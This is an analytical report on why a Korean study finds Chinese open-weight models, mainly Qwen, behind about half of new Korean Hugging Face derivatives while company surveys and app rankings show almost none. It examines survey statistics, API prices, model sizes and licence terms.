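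DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so Chinese firms' sales figures would also exclude their use of the models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. This is a direct estimate of dependence, which a count of derivatives cannot provide, but it covers only one system at one company.

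The chairs want Congress to support American alternatives, and they compare Chinese AI models to Huawei's network equipment, which the United States is paying billions of dollars to remove. Their goal may have influenced which cases they emphasised, but the operating details come from the companies.

The chairs also call South Korea "an early warning", citing public reports that an attacker used a Chinese-made tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several large Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The break-ins raise a serious concern about freely available models, but they have little to do with Choi's count, because an attacker can download DeepSeek whether or not Korean developers build on it.

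### Cases from Japan and Singapore

Some Japanese companies have built in-house models on Qwen. 今泉 (2026) warned in *【ソブリンAIリスク】日本企業はなぜQwenを使うのか？*, a September blog post for executives, that those companies might have to stop using the models immediately if they trade with American firms and Washington puts Chinese AI developers on a trade blacklist. He had Google's Gemini write much of the analysis and did not count the companies affected, so the post is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

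Other Japanese organisations have chosen American models. Hsiao (2026), in *Japan's enterprises and startups adopt Nvidia open models for specialized AI*, described companies and research institutes adapting Nvidia's open Nemotron models to Japanese and to the needs of particular industries and the public sector.

AI Singapore, a publicly funded programme, develops the SEA-LION models for South-East Asian languages. It based earlier versions on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, and released one based on Qwen in November 2025.

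## What companies say, which apps people use and what public code shows

Choi also looked for Chinese AI in three other places and found far less of it. No company in his survey said it used a Chinese AI service. No Chinese chatbot was among Korea's ten most popular, and he found no mention of a Chinese model in the public code of 36 major companies. Only the code of individual programmers was at all similar to the uploads to Hugging Face. These results can all be accurate, mainly because few companies adapt open-weight models and because a company that runs its own copy of Qwen isn't using a Chinese service.

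### The survey of 102 companies

Choi surveyed 102 small, medium-sized and mid-tier companies, but no conglomerates such as Samsung. 김 reported that none of the companies said they used Chinese AI services.

All 102 companies in the survey answered no, which is compatible with anything from no users to about 3 percent among all such companies. If p is the share of all such companies that would answer yes, the chance that 102 picked at random all answer no is (1 − p)^102. That chance is 36 percent if p is 1 percent, 4.5 percent if p is 3 percent, and about 1 in 46,000 if p is 10 percent. Statisticians usually treat a value of p as incompatible with the data once the chance drops below 5 percent, which happens here when p reaches 2.9 percent.

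This calculation assumes that Choi picked the companies at random. The press accounts don't explain how he found them, which industries they belong to or who answered for each one. A hundred machine-parts makers would reveal little about software companies, and a finance director may give a different answer from an engineer at the same company. The 3 percent limit also applies only to the share of companies that would say they use a Chinese service. The share that actually use one could be higher if some respondents were mistaken or chose not to admit it.

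### Objections to Chinese models

In Choi's survey, companies' most common objection to Chinese models was potential data leaks, at 80.2 percent, followed by opaque handling of personal data, at 67.7 percent. Only 31.3 percent doubted the models' performance and quality. 이 presented these as reasons for not using Chinese models, while Lee described the first two as concerns about them. These descriptions differ because a company can worry about a model and still use it.

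The percentages can't be shares of all 102 companies. The published share for data leaks is 80.2 percent, but 81 companies out of 102 would be 79.4 percent and 82 would be 80.4 percent. The only total up to 102 that fits all the published percentages is 96, assuming that they share one base and that Choi did not weight the answers. With a base of 96, 77 companies cited data leaks, 65 the handling of personal data and 30 quality.

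Six companies are therefore missing from this part of the survey. They may have skipped the question, or they may use no AI and have had no opinion. A more important possibility is that Choi asked only companies that do not use Chinese models, as 이's wording suggests, in which case some of the six may have been users. That would be consistent with the zero for Chinese services if they had downloaded a model instead of subscribing to a service. The coverage doesn't show which explanation is right, but anyone with the questionnaire could check quickly.

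The percentages add up to well over 100, so the companies could choose more than one answer. At least 46 of the 96 must have cited both data leaks and the handling of personal data. Both concerns apply mainly to using a chatbot app or an API, not to running a downloaded copy of Qwen on the company's own machine.

Korean managers had good reason to think of an app, since many people in Korea first heard of Chinese language models through the restrictions on DeepSeek's chatbot. In February 2025 several ministries and companies blocked the chatbot on work computers, and new downloads stopped for about two months after the privacy regulator raised concerns about its handling of personal data.

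Quality was a much less common objection, so poor quality is apparently not the reason most of these companies avoid Chinese models. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a respondent who has already ruled out a product over data leaks has little reason to assess its quality, and one who has never tried it can't say much about its quality.

### The most popular chatbot apps

No Chinese service was among the ten chatbot apps with the most users in Korea in July 2026. American companies dominate this market. In April, ChatGPT had 23.45 million monthly users, Gemini had 8.45 million and Claude had 2.41 million, according to figures from the app analytics company WiseApp cited in Asiae's *Wave of Global Entrants... 82% Reliance on Foreign AI*. ChatGPT's total is equivalent to nearly half of South Korea's population.

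The top ten shows that no Chinese company has a consumer chatbot in Korea anywhere near as popular as ChatGPT. It doesn't show how many people use lower-ranked apps, so a Chinese chatbot in eleventh place might have a few thousand users or several hundred thousand.

The app ranking and the upload count cover largely different models. The upload count leaves out closed models, including those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The app ranking can miss Qwen, which can reach Korean users through other companies' products, because it classifies apps by publisher rather than by underlying model. If a Korean company in the top ten used a fine-tuned Qwen to answer its customers, its app would still count as Korean.

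The two lists differ because app users and developers need different things. Someone who wants help with an email opens a finished product and may never learn which model it uses, while a developer needs weights to download or an API to call, and cares about things like the model's size and licence terms. ChatGPT's popularity with app users doesn't make it available to developers as a base model.

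### Public code on GitHub

Programmers store code on GitHub in project folders called repositories, which they can make public. A program that runs a language model has to identify the model somewhere, often by its Hugging Face name, such as "Qwen/Qwen3-8B". Anyone can search public repositories for these names.

Choi found no mention of Chinese models in the public repositories of 36 major Korean companies, according to 이. He also found that 14 of 57 repositories by individual Korean developers (24.6 percent) involved Chinese models, 李 and 唐 reported. If the 57 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be between about 15 and 37 percent.

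The difference between companies and individuals is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 93 companies and individuals, 14 mentioned or used a Chinese model, and all 14 were among the 57 individuals. If the 14 had been distributed at random, the probability of this would be about 1 in 1,900. The comparison is slightly uneven, because each company may have hundreds of repositories, while each individual is apparently represented by only one. Correcting for this would strengthen the result, since a company with more code has more chances to mention Qwen.

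This comparison is useful because searching a file for a name gives the same result whoever wrote the file, whereas survey results depend on managers' memory, honesty and understanding of the questions. Major companies and individuals clearly differ either in which models they use or in what they let the public see.

The second possibility is serious because companies mostly keep their products' code private, since publishing it would help competitors and attackers. They tend to publish research code, examples for customers and tools for other programmers. A company could run Qwen in ten products without a trace of it on GitHub. Even in public code, a programmer can keep the model's name in a private settings file, or give a fine-tuned copy a new name that a search for "Qwen" would not find.

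Naver Cloud, a major Korean company, lost its place in the government's sovereign AI project this year for using components of Qwen, Moon reported. The press accounts do not list the 36 companies, so Naver may not have been among them. Still, its case shows why a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that big companies avoid Chinese models.

Searches can also find repositories whose developers never ran a Chinese model. A student might mention Qwen in a table comparing ten models, or write a program that lets users choose among dozens. The 14 repositories are therefore evidence that individual developers know about and consider Chinese models, and probably that many use them.

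The 24.6 percent of GitHub repositories with Chinese models also can't be compared directly with the 49.3 percent of uploads derived from them. Every model in the upload count has a base model that had to be Chinese, American or Korean. A GitHub repository may contain no language model at all, or it may call GPT through an API. If only 28 of the 57 repositories used open-weight models, the 14 with Chinese ones would be half of those. The press accounts don't give the actual number, so the GitHub result neither confirms nor contradicts the upload count.

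### The same chatbot in each source

The results can differ even when no one makes a mistake. For example, suppose the developer in Daejeon who built a chatbot from Qwen for an online bookshop uploads the model, and the shop installs it on its own machine.

| Choi's source | Chinese AI found | How the bookshop's chatbot would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads to Hugging Face | 909 of 1,845 new models | As a Chinese-based model |
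| Company survey | 0 of 102 companies | Probably as a "no", because the shop buys nothing from a Chinese company |
| Chatbot app ranking | None of the top 10 | Not at all, because customers use it on the shop's website |
| Public code of major companies | 0 of 36 companies | Not at all, because neither the shop nor the developer is a major company |
| Public code of individuals | 14 of 57 repositories | As a repository with a Chinese model, if she shares her code and Choi samples it |

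In this case, a Korean business serves its customers with a Chinese model every day, and only the sources that cover developers would show it. According to 李 and 唐, the Korean news agency Yonhap similarly concluded from the study that company surveys and app use alone can't give a full picture of how Koreans use Chinese AI.

### Companies and uploaders are different groups

The 49.3 percent from the upload count is a share of models, all made by people who had already decided to adapt an open-weight model, while the survey result is a share of companies, most of which have probably never considered doing so.

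If 2 percent of small and mid-sized companies adapt open-weight models and half of those choose a Chinese one, the same share as among uploaders, then 1 percent of companies have a Chinese-based model. A random sample of 102 companies would include none of them 36 percent of the time. The survey could therefore easily show no Chinese-based models when they make up half of all adapted models, even if every respondent knew the facts and reported them.

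By the same reasoning, if companies choose Chinese models as often as uploaders do, and respondents would have reported them, the survey is compatible with at most about 6 percent of companies adapting open-weight models. The real share is probably well below that, because fine-tuning requires a programmer who knows how to do it and a problem that an ordinary chatbot subscription can't solve.

There are also far fewer uploaders than businesses. Choi identified 1,993 Korea-linked accounts, many of which belong to students, researchers and hobbyists. Korea has about eight million small and medium-sized businesses, most of them very small. Even if each account belonged to a different business, a random sample of 102 businesses would be unlikely to include any with an account.

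This difference alone is enough to reconcile the survey with the upload count, so the zero can be explained without hidden use of Chinese AI. Hidden use is still possible, though. Companies can run Qwen without adapting it, or buy software from a supplier that does, and neither would show up on Hugging Face.

Liu Shaoshan, the Shenzhen researcher, gave 李 and 唐 a similar explanation for the discrepancy. He said the platform's data reflect developers' actual technical choices, while company surveys reflect formal purchasing, deployment and compliance, so the two don't contradict each other. His account also fits the code search, because an individual can try a new model and share the code the same day, without the legal review a major company may require.

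Liu's account works less well for companies that use Chinese models seriously. It implies that a Chinese model would show up in a survey once a company had formally adopted it, but that depends on how the company gets the model and who fills in the survey.

### Services and downloaded models

김, 李 and 唐 all describe the survey question as being about Chinese AI services. That term usually means something a company signs up for, such as DeepSeek's chatbot or Alibaba's API, so a company that self-hosts Qwen could honestly answer no.

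Airbnb, for example, runs its own customised versions of Qwen and had paid no Chinese developer, so it could defensibly have answered "no" if a Korean surveyor had asked whether it used a Chinese AI service.

Some Korean companies use Chinese models commercially. An official at one of them told Moon that it mainly uses models such as Qwen and DeepSeek for services with high user traffic, and Ma identified the company as an AI start-up. One start-up is consistent with a rate below 3 percent, so the quotation doesn't refute the survey. The survey's wording matters, though, because the start-up might have answered no if it hosts the models itself, while an accurate answer would be yes if it sends requests to DeepSeek's own API.

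The companies objected to data leaks and the handling of personal data, which are mainly problems with services. Together with the reported wording, these objections make it likely that at least some respondents had only services in mind. It is unclear how many of the 102 were running a downloaded Chinese model, and it could be none.

### What a company knows about its software

Many companies buy software with AI built in, such as a customer service chatbot or a program that summarises meetings. The supplier chooses the model and may replace it without telling anyone. If the bookshop's owner had bought the chatbot from an agency, she might know only that it was made in Daejeon and works well in Korean.

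Kim Hyun-ju, of the Korea AI and Software Industry Association, favours this explanation. She told 김 that there was a large gap between what happens in development and what companies perceive. She also suggested that organisations commissioning AI products should specify the base model and its licence in the contract, which suggests that buyers do not already know them. Kim speaks for the industry that supplies these products, so she is well placed to know. However, she gave no figures on how many buyers are unaware, and she expects such contract terms to create business for Korean models.

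Many companies could be using Chinese models without knowing it. If 20 percent of the companies relied on Chinese models through software they had bought, a random sample of 102 would contain about 20 of them. A result of zero would be reasonably likely only if at least 85 percent of such companies were unaware that they used the models. That proportion is high but believable for software whose supplier has no reason to mention the model.

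In July, three months before Choi's report, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told reporters that the public uses American AI services while industry uses Chinese open-weight models, according to 김. Bae knows the industry because he ran LG AI Research before joining the government, but his ministry funds Korean alternatives to those models. His description matches the app ranking and the uploads. It matches the survey only if most of the companies using Chinese models were outside the group Choi surveyed or didn't think of those models as Chinese services.

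### Reluctance to admit use

Some respondents may have known they used Chinese AI and preferred not to say so. Four in five companies that answered the question about objections cited data leaks, so a manager who reported using a Chinese service would be admitting to something most of those companies considered risky. Customers might object too.

Reluctance is still a weaker explanation than ignorance. If 20 percent of companies used Chinese services, at least 85 percent of those users would have had to deny it deliberately. People differ in how cautious they are, and a few normally don't mind answering. Three or four users might all be too reluctant to admit it, but twenty probably wouldn't be.

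Researchers can measure this kind of concealment with a list experiment. They give half the companies a list of, say, four ordinary software products and ask only how many they use. The other half get the same list plus a Chinese AI service. If the second group's average is 0.1 higher, about 10 percent of companies use the Chinese service, although no company has had to admit it. The method needs a large sample. With 51 companies in each half, and answers that typically vary by about one product, the margin of error would be roughly 39 percentage points.

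It would be more practical to ask the person who runs each company's software which models the company uses. The survey could list Qwen and DeepSeek by name, with separate boxes for an API, a downloaded copy and a product bought from a supplier. This would remove most of the confusion between services and models. Respondents would know which models are in bought-in products only if their suppliers had told them, so Kim's proposal for contracts would also make future surveys more accurate.

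## Price, model sizes and language support

Choi gave several practical reasons for the popularity of Chinese models in Korea, and of Qwen in particular: low prices, a wide choice of sizes, training in 119 languages, and plenty of tools and examples. Low prices help explain why a company would use a Chinese model through an API. Developers who download weights can get Qwen, Gemma and Llama for free, so the choice of sizes is a more likely reason than price for them to pick Qwen.

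### The two price comparisons

Lee reported from the study that output tokens from Chinese models cost about 1/34 as much as those from comparable top models, but a full run of a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) costs about 1/4 as much. API providers charge separately for output tokens, which a model writes, and input tokens, which it reads.

Both ratios can be true if the cheaper model writes more tokens. For example, if the expensive model completes the benchmark with 1 million output tokens at $34 per million, the total is $34. If the Chinese model costs a quarter of that, or $8.50, at $1 per million, it must have written 8.5 million tokens. Such differences can arise because many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for the reasoning too.

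But the answer of 8.5 is right only if both ratios compare the same two models at the same prices, and if output tokens make up the whole bill. 李 and 唐 said the comparison was between top models of the same class. Neither they nor Lee named the models.

The 1/34 figure best matches the price of DeepSeek's V4 Pro relative to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Deepseek makes its 75 percent discount permanent* lists V4 Pro at $0.87 per million output tokens and GPT-5.5 at $30, which is 34.5 times as much. Without the discount, V4 Pro would cost $3.48.

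The closest match to the one-quarter figure is an older comparison with a different American model. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, put the cost of running its benchmark at $1,071 for V4 Pro and $4,811 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or 4.5 times as much. V4 Pro's lower price had not yet taken effect, since the South China Morning Post later put its cost at $268, a quarter of the April figure. The table shows how many times as expensive the American models were.

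| American model compared with V4 Pro | Price of output tokens | Cost of the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, before the discount | 7.2 times | 4.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.7, after the discount | 28.7 times | about 19 times |
| GPT-5.5, after the discount | 34.5 times | about 12 times |

If Choi used these figures, most of the gap between his two ratios doesn't come from how much text the models produce. The ratio falls from 34.5 to 4.5, a factor of 7.7. The discount accounts for a factor of 4 and the switch from GPT-5.5 to the slightly cheaper Opus 4.7 for a factor of 1.2, which leaves 1.6 for everything else. V4 Pro's long outputs do narrow the cost difference, since it used 190 million output tokens on the benchmark, among the most of any model Artificial Analysis had tested. Input tokens also narrow it, because GPT-5.5's input price is only 11.5 times V4 Pro's. After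 the discount, running the benchmark on the American models cost 12 to 19 times as much as on V4 Pro, so "fourfold" would have understated DeepSeek's advantage.

This identification rests only on matching numbers, and Choi may have compared another pair. No single ratio could describe Chinese models in general. The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* gives 3 cents for DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash, 86 cents for Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, $1.86 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.15 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The article describes these as costs for the full benchmark, but they must be costs per task, since a full run of V4-Flash cost $113 in April. Kimi K3 therefore costs about 29 times as much to run as V4-Flash, which is also Chinese, and a little under half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol.

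"Comparable" is also generous. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424*, V4 Pro costs $0.12 per task against $1.10 for Claude Opus 5 at its low-effort setting. But at their highest settings, Opus 5 scores 51 on Artificial Analysis' index and V4 Pro scores 31. American companies also have cheap models. After price cuts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna became cheaper per task than the August version of V4 Pro, with nearly the same ability.

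### Who benefits from a low API price

A low price per token matters most to a service with many users. Suppose a Korean company's chatbot writes a million 500-token answers a day. At the prices in The Decoder, the output would cost $435 a day from V4 Pro and $15,000 from GPT-5.5. The official who told Moon that a Korean company mainly uses Chinese models for high-traffic services was presumably thinking of sums like these. The bookshop, with perhaps 200 answers a day, would pay 9 cents a day for V4 Pro or $3 for GPT-5.5, and the owner might well pay the $3 for better answers.

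A developer who self-hosts a model pays for graphics cards and electricity rather than by the token, and the amount depends on the model's size and how many people use it. A Qwen model with 8 billion weights needs about the same hardware as a Llama model with 8 billion. The price comparison therefore does little to explain Qwen's lead in the upload count, where it competes with other free models. If the comparison was with V4 Pro, the striking price is that of a model whose family accounts for only 19 of the 1,845 new derivatives.

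### The hardware for a small and a very large model

To run a model at a reasonable speed, a developer normally needs enough graphics card memory to hold all its weights. The bookshop's Qwen model has 8 billion weights. Compressed to 4 bits, or half a byte, each, they take up 4 gigabytes, and the model runs on a good laptop.

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per dollar* lists V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion weights. At half a byte each, they take up 800 gigabytes, which would fill ten 80-gigabyte data-centre cards costing tens of thousands of dollars each. Anyone running the model would need more than ten, because the cards must also hold intermediate results for every conversation in progress.

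Fine-tuning widens the difference. A common way of training every weight in a model needs about 16 bytes per weight, because the software also stores the latest adjustment to each weight and a record of earlier ones. That comes to 128 gigabytes for the small Qwen and 25,600 gigabytes, or 320 cards, for V4 Pro. Low-rank adaptation avoids most of this memory use, but the unchanged weights must still be in memory, so V4 Pro would still need more than its ten cards.

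A very large model can still be cheap through an API because the provider shares its machines among many customers. SemiAnalysis found that V4 Pro, running on a chip from the American company AMD, cost $0.006 per million tokens when each user received 66 tokens a second and $0.051 when each received 188. The cost rises because a machine that answers each user faster can serve fewer users at once. A company that bought the same machine for one chatbot with few users would bear its full cost even though it sat idle most of the time.

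### Sizes and languages in the five families

Qwen models come in sizes for nearly every budget. The smallest model in the generation that Alibaba released in April 2025 has 0.6 billion weights and can run on a phone. Alibaba announced a Qwen with 2.4 trillion weights on 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 벤치마크 점수 3점에 30배 비용 내야하나*. That model would need at least 15 of the 80-gigabyte cards, even with each weight stored in 4 bits.

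The table compares one generation from each of the five model families that reporters named most often in Choi's count. All the makers have released other models, some of them newer. The makers reported the language figures themselves.

| Family and generation | Sizes, in billions of weights | Languages | New Korean derivatives, whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (2025) | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 30, 32, 235 | 119 | 864 |
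| Gemma 3 (2025) | 0.27, 1, 4, 12, 27 | More than 140 in the larger sizes | about 271 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2, text models (2024) | 1, 3, 8, 70, 405 | 8, not including Korean | about 255 |
| EXAONE 4.0 (2025) | 1.2, 32 | Korean, English, Spanish | 171 |
| Kanana 1.5 (2025) | 2.1, 8, 15.7 | Mainly Korean and English | 49 |

The number of languages Qwen supports does not explain its lead well. Google claims more languages for Gemma than Alibaba does for Qwen, but Gemma has less than a third as many Korean derivatives. Meta did not list Korean among Llama's supported languages, yet Korean developers still adapt Llama more than EXAONE. A developer who needs a Korean chatbot gains nothing from Qwen's other 118 languages unless some of its users speak them.

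The range of model sizes fits the results better. EXAONE 4.0 has nothing between 1.2 and 32 billion weights, the range a developer with one good graphics card would consider. She could use an older EXAONE with 7.8 billion, but Qwen3 has five sizes in that gap, all from the same generation. She can test the smallest on her five thousand customer questions and, if the answers are poor, move up a size without changing much of her code.

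Timing also supports this explanation. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the same month Qwen3 came out. The smallest Llama 4 model had 109 billion weights, which take up about 55 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, too much for any ordinary gaming card. Developers who wanted a small model had to leave Llama or keep using its 2024 versions. From May 2025, Qwen was the base of at least 40 percent of new derivatives worldwide in Lambert and Brand's count. Other things also changed that spring, including the quality of the models, so the timing is suggestive but not conclusive.

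Choi told 이 that Korean open models need to come in a variety of sizes, with licences that allow commercial use and tools and examples for fine-tuning. Kim Hyun-ju of the Korea AI and Software Industry Association told 김 that Korea needs small models and models for particular industries as well as the very large ones the government is funding.

### Tools, compressed copies and examples

Fine-tuning rarely works the first time, so it helps to choose a model that many other developers have already adapted. A developer can then copy settings from a working project, find fixes for error messages, or download a compressed copy that someone else has tested. Alibaba publishes compressed versions of many Qwen models, but Google and LG AI Research do the same for some of theirs, so Qwen's advantage is mainly in how much other people have added.

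Luong (2026) wrote *Two Loops* for the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China. The paper described a feedback loop in which wide adoption of Chinese models leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. As evidence, Luong cited the more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, the most for any model family on Hugging Face at the time.

If the loop is real, the number of derivatives both measures Qwen's popularity and adds to it, which makes it hard to tell how strong the effect is. The loop also can't explain how Qwen overtook the others, because in 2023 American models, mainly Llama, had the most tools and examples, and 79.5 percent of new Korean derivatives used an American base. Tools may help Qwen keep its lead, but something else, such as better small models, must have given developers a reason to switch.

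### Performance in Korean

The Taiwanese technology newspaper DigiTimes reports that Qwen models hold the top four places on South Korea's K-AI Leaderboard, ahead of models from LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Naver. This is the most direct evidence that developers can choose Qwen without getting weaker results in Korean. It also undermines the most obvious reason to prefer a Korean model, the expectation that it would know the language better.

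A ranking doesn't show the margins between models, however, and four places for one family could be four versions of much the same model. Test scores also may not measure what matters to a shop. A model can answer exam questions in Korean and still use the wrong level of politeness, which changes Korean verb endings, with a customer. Fine-tuning on good examples can correct that, so the developer may care more about how well a model learns from her five thousand answers than about its score before fine-tuning.

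Language support also affects cost. Every model divides text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a model with few Korean tokens needs more of them for the same Korean sentence. Two models with the same price per token can therefore cost different amounts for the same Korean reply. Price comparisons that use benchmarks mostly in English, such as the one from Artificial Analysis, do not capture this difference.

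### Why DeepSeek has so few derivatives

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model alarmed investors and Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of value of any company in US stock market history, according to Stanford HAI. Such news brings people to a chatbot app, but DeepSeek's current models are too large for a student's graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Even V4-Flash, the smaller of the two, has 284 billion weights and needs 142 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. Programmers who like DeepSeek's models therefore tend to use them through a cheap API, which produces no derivative models.

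The count of 19 may also be too low, because Choi may have included Korean derivatives of DeepSeek's small Qwen-based models among Qwen's 864. But those small models are nearly two years old, and anyone who wants a small model now can use a newer Qwen directly.

### Evidence about developers' motives

Outsiders can check API prices, model sizes and leaderboard rankings, but the claim that these lead Korean developers to choose Qwen is an inference. Choi's survey covered companies, not the people behind the 1,993 accounts. Liu Shaoshan told 李 and 唐 that developers look at performance, cost, ease of use and the maturity of the surrounding tools, which is plausible but is an expert's opinion about developers in general. The official who spoke to Moon had direct experience of running busy services but had no reason to discuss uploads.

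Choi's data could provide a better test of whether Qwen leads because it comes in sizes its competitors lack. If so, its share of new derivatives should be largest at sizes where competitors have no recent model, such as 14 billion weights, and smaller at around 4 billion, where Gemma also has one. A similar lead at every size would suggest that quality, tools or habit explains it. The uploaded files show how many weights most models have, so the test would need no new survey.

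## Licences and how their terms have changed

Most Qwen models come with a licence that allows commercial use, while LG's standard licence for EXAONE 4.0 forbids it. Several Chinese companies tightened their terms in 2026, but mostly for very large models or for model families that few Korean developers adapt. A Korean company that already has a Qwen model under the permissive licence can keep using it whatever Alibaba decides, though it has no right to the next version.

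### What Apache 2.0 permits

The permissive licence is Apache 2.0, which the Apache Software Foundation published for ordinary software and AI companies now apply to model weights. SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* (2004) gives everyone a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable" right to copy, change and distribute the work. It sets no limit on revenue, number of users or type of business.

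The bookshop's developer in Daejeon can therefore fine-tune Qwen, install it for the shop and sell another copy to the record shop in Busan. She has duties only when she passes on a copy. She must then include the licence, mark the files she changed and keep the existing copyright notices. A customer using the shop's chatbot receives no copy of the model, so running it triggers none of these duties. The developer can also set her own terms for her changes. She may say that her model is based on Qwen, but the licence gives her no wider right to use Alibaba's trademarks.

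Alibaba provides Qwen "as is", with no warranty that it works or that it respects other people's rights. If a court found that Alibaba had unlawfully trained Qwen on a publisher's books, a company using the model might have to stop and would have no claim against Alibaba under the licence. A company automatically loses the patent licence that came with the model if it sues anyone for patent infringement over the model.

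Alibaba has not used Apache 2.0 for every Qwen model. In 2024 it limited the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to non-commercial use and released the 72-billion-parameter model under the *Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask Alibaba Cloud for permission. Meta has had a similar rule for Llama since 2023, with a threshold of 700 million. In 2025 Alibaba released all the main Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0.

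### EXAONE's non-commercial licence

EXAONE 4.0 is licensed under the non-commercial version of LG Management Development Institute's *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.2*. Anyone can download and change the weights, but only for research and education. The licence bars any product or service that earns money "directly or indirectly", which would cover a shop's customer service chatbot. The ban also applies to derivatives and the text they produce. The licence also prohibits using EXAONE to develop a model that competes with LG's own.

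| | Apache 2.0 | EXAONE 1.2, non-commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Yes | Only with a separate contract |
| Can the maker withdraw the licence? | No | Yes |
| Can the maker change the terms for a copy already downloaded? | No | Yes, and continued use counts as acceptance |
| Rights in a derivative | The developer can set terms for her own changes | LG owns the derivative |
| Name of a derivative | Developer's choice, within trademark law | Must begin with "EXAONE" |

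If LG ends the agreement, users must stop using the model, destroy every copy, including backups, and confirm in writing that they have done so. A Korean company that runs an Apache-licensed Qwen model on its own machines therefore has a firmer legal right to keep using it than a Korean laboratory that runs EXAONE 4.0 on the standard terms. A commercial contract with LG could give a customer better protection.

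Under the licence, any of Choi's 171 new EXAONE derivatives that are built on EXAONE 4.0 cannot lawfully go into a commercial product without LG's agreement, so they are even weaker evidence of business use than the Qwen derivatives. If the bookshop wanted to leave Alibaba, it would need a contract with LG before replacing Qwen with EXAONE 4.0.

LG has since chosen more open terms for its largest model. On 31 July 2026 LG AI Research released K-EXAONE 2.0, developed for the government's sovereign AI project, and announced that it had moved the model to the Apache 2.0 licence. Its model card, *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, confirms the licence. Few of the developers in Choi's count could run the model, however, because it has 750 billion weights and LG's instructions call for 16 Nvidia H200 data-centre cards.

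### Revenue limits on the largest Chinese models

The changes of 2026 did not all go in one direction, as this selection shows.

| Date in 2026 | Model and maker | Terms for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| April | Hy3 Preview (Tencent) | Excludes South Korea |
| July | Hy3 (Tencent) | Apache 2.0 |
| 27 July | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Separate contract for model-hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million a year |
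| 12 August | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B (Alibaba) | Separate licence for model hosts and AI work assistants with revenue above $50 million a year |
| 14 August | Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | Apache 2.0 |
| 5 November | Ernie 5.5 Flash Base (Baidu) | Excludes South Korea, the EU and the UK |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | No weights released |
| November | H3-Image (MiniMax) | Excludes South Korea, the EU, the UK and the US |
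| Late November | Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview (Baidu) | Apache 2.0 |

The licence for Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2, required only that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quoted the stricter clause that replaced this condition. A company must sign a contract with Moonshot before using K3 "for any commercial purpose" if it or any of its affiliates runs a "Model as a Service" business and their combined revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months.

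The reference to affiliates could matter in Korea, where large business groups have many subsidiaries. If one subsidiary hosts models for customers, another might need Moonshot's permission to use K3 for its own customer service. Most Korean companies don't host models and can ignore the clause.

They may still pay for it indirectly. Interconnected called the threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of the revenue they would earn from K3, according to Reuters reporting cited in Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*. The talks were at an early stage. At Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens, a host that agreed to 30 percent would keep $10.50, which would leave it less room to undercut Moonshot.

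Alibaba's $50 million condition also covers "AI work assistants", which 김 described as products that help with coding or office work. Alibaba also sells these products, so the condition applies to its direct competitors. A Korean office-software company with revenue of 100 billion won, or about $76 million at the exchange rate 김 used, would need a licence to build its assistant on this model. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) found no geographic restrictions in the terms.

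These conditions hardly affect the models in Choi's count. The model they cover has 2.4 trillion weights and came out less than three weeks before the count ended. Two days after releasing it, Alibaba released the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0 (eWeek, *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*).

### Closed flagships and fewer small models

Alibaba went further in November and did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasted this with earlier Qwen flagships. But according to Qwen's model card, Qwen3.8 was the first Max-class model released with open weights, and Alibaba had kept Qwen3.7-Max closed. The open release therefore looks like a three-month exception to Alibaba's usual practice of keeping its Max models closed.

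Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon warned in July that Chinese companies might close their models once open releases had served their purpose, 김 reported. Alibaba has closed its top models, but so far not its smaller ones. TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reported that Alibaba would release the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models in stages. Alibaba published the weights of one, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

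Qwen's recent generations include fewer open models and no small ones, which may matter more to Korean developers than changes in licence terms. Qwen's release list on GitHub shows eight open models for Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 397 billion weights, but only two for Qwen3.6 (27 and 35 billion) and two for Qwen3.8 (27 billion and 2.4 trillion). It shows no new model with fewer than 27 billion weights between 2 March and mid-August.

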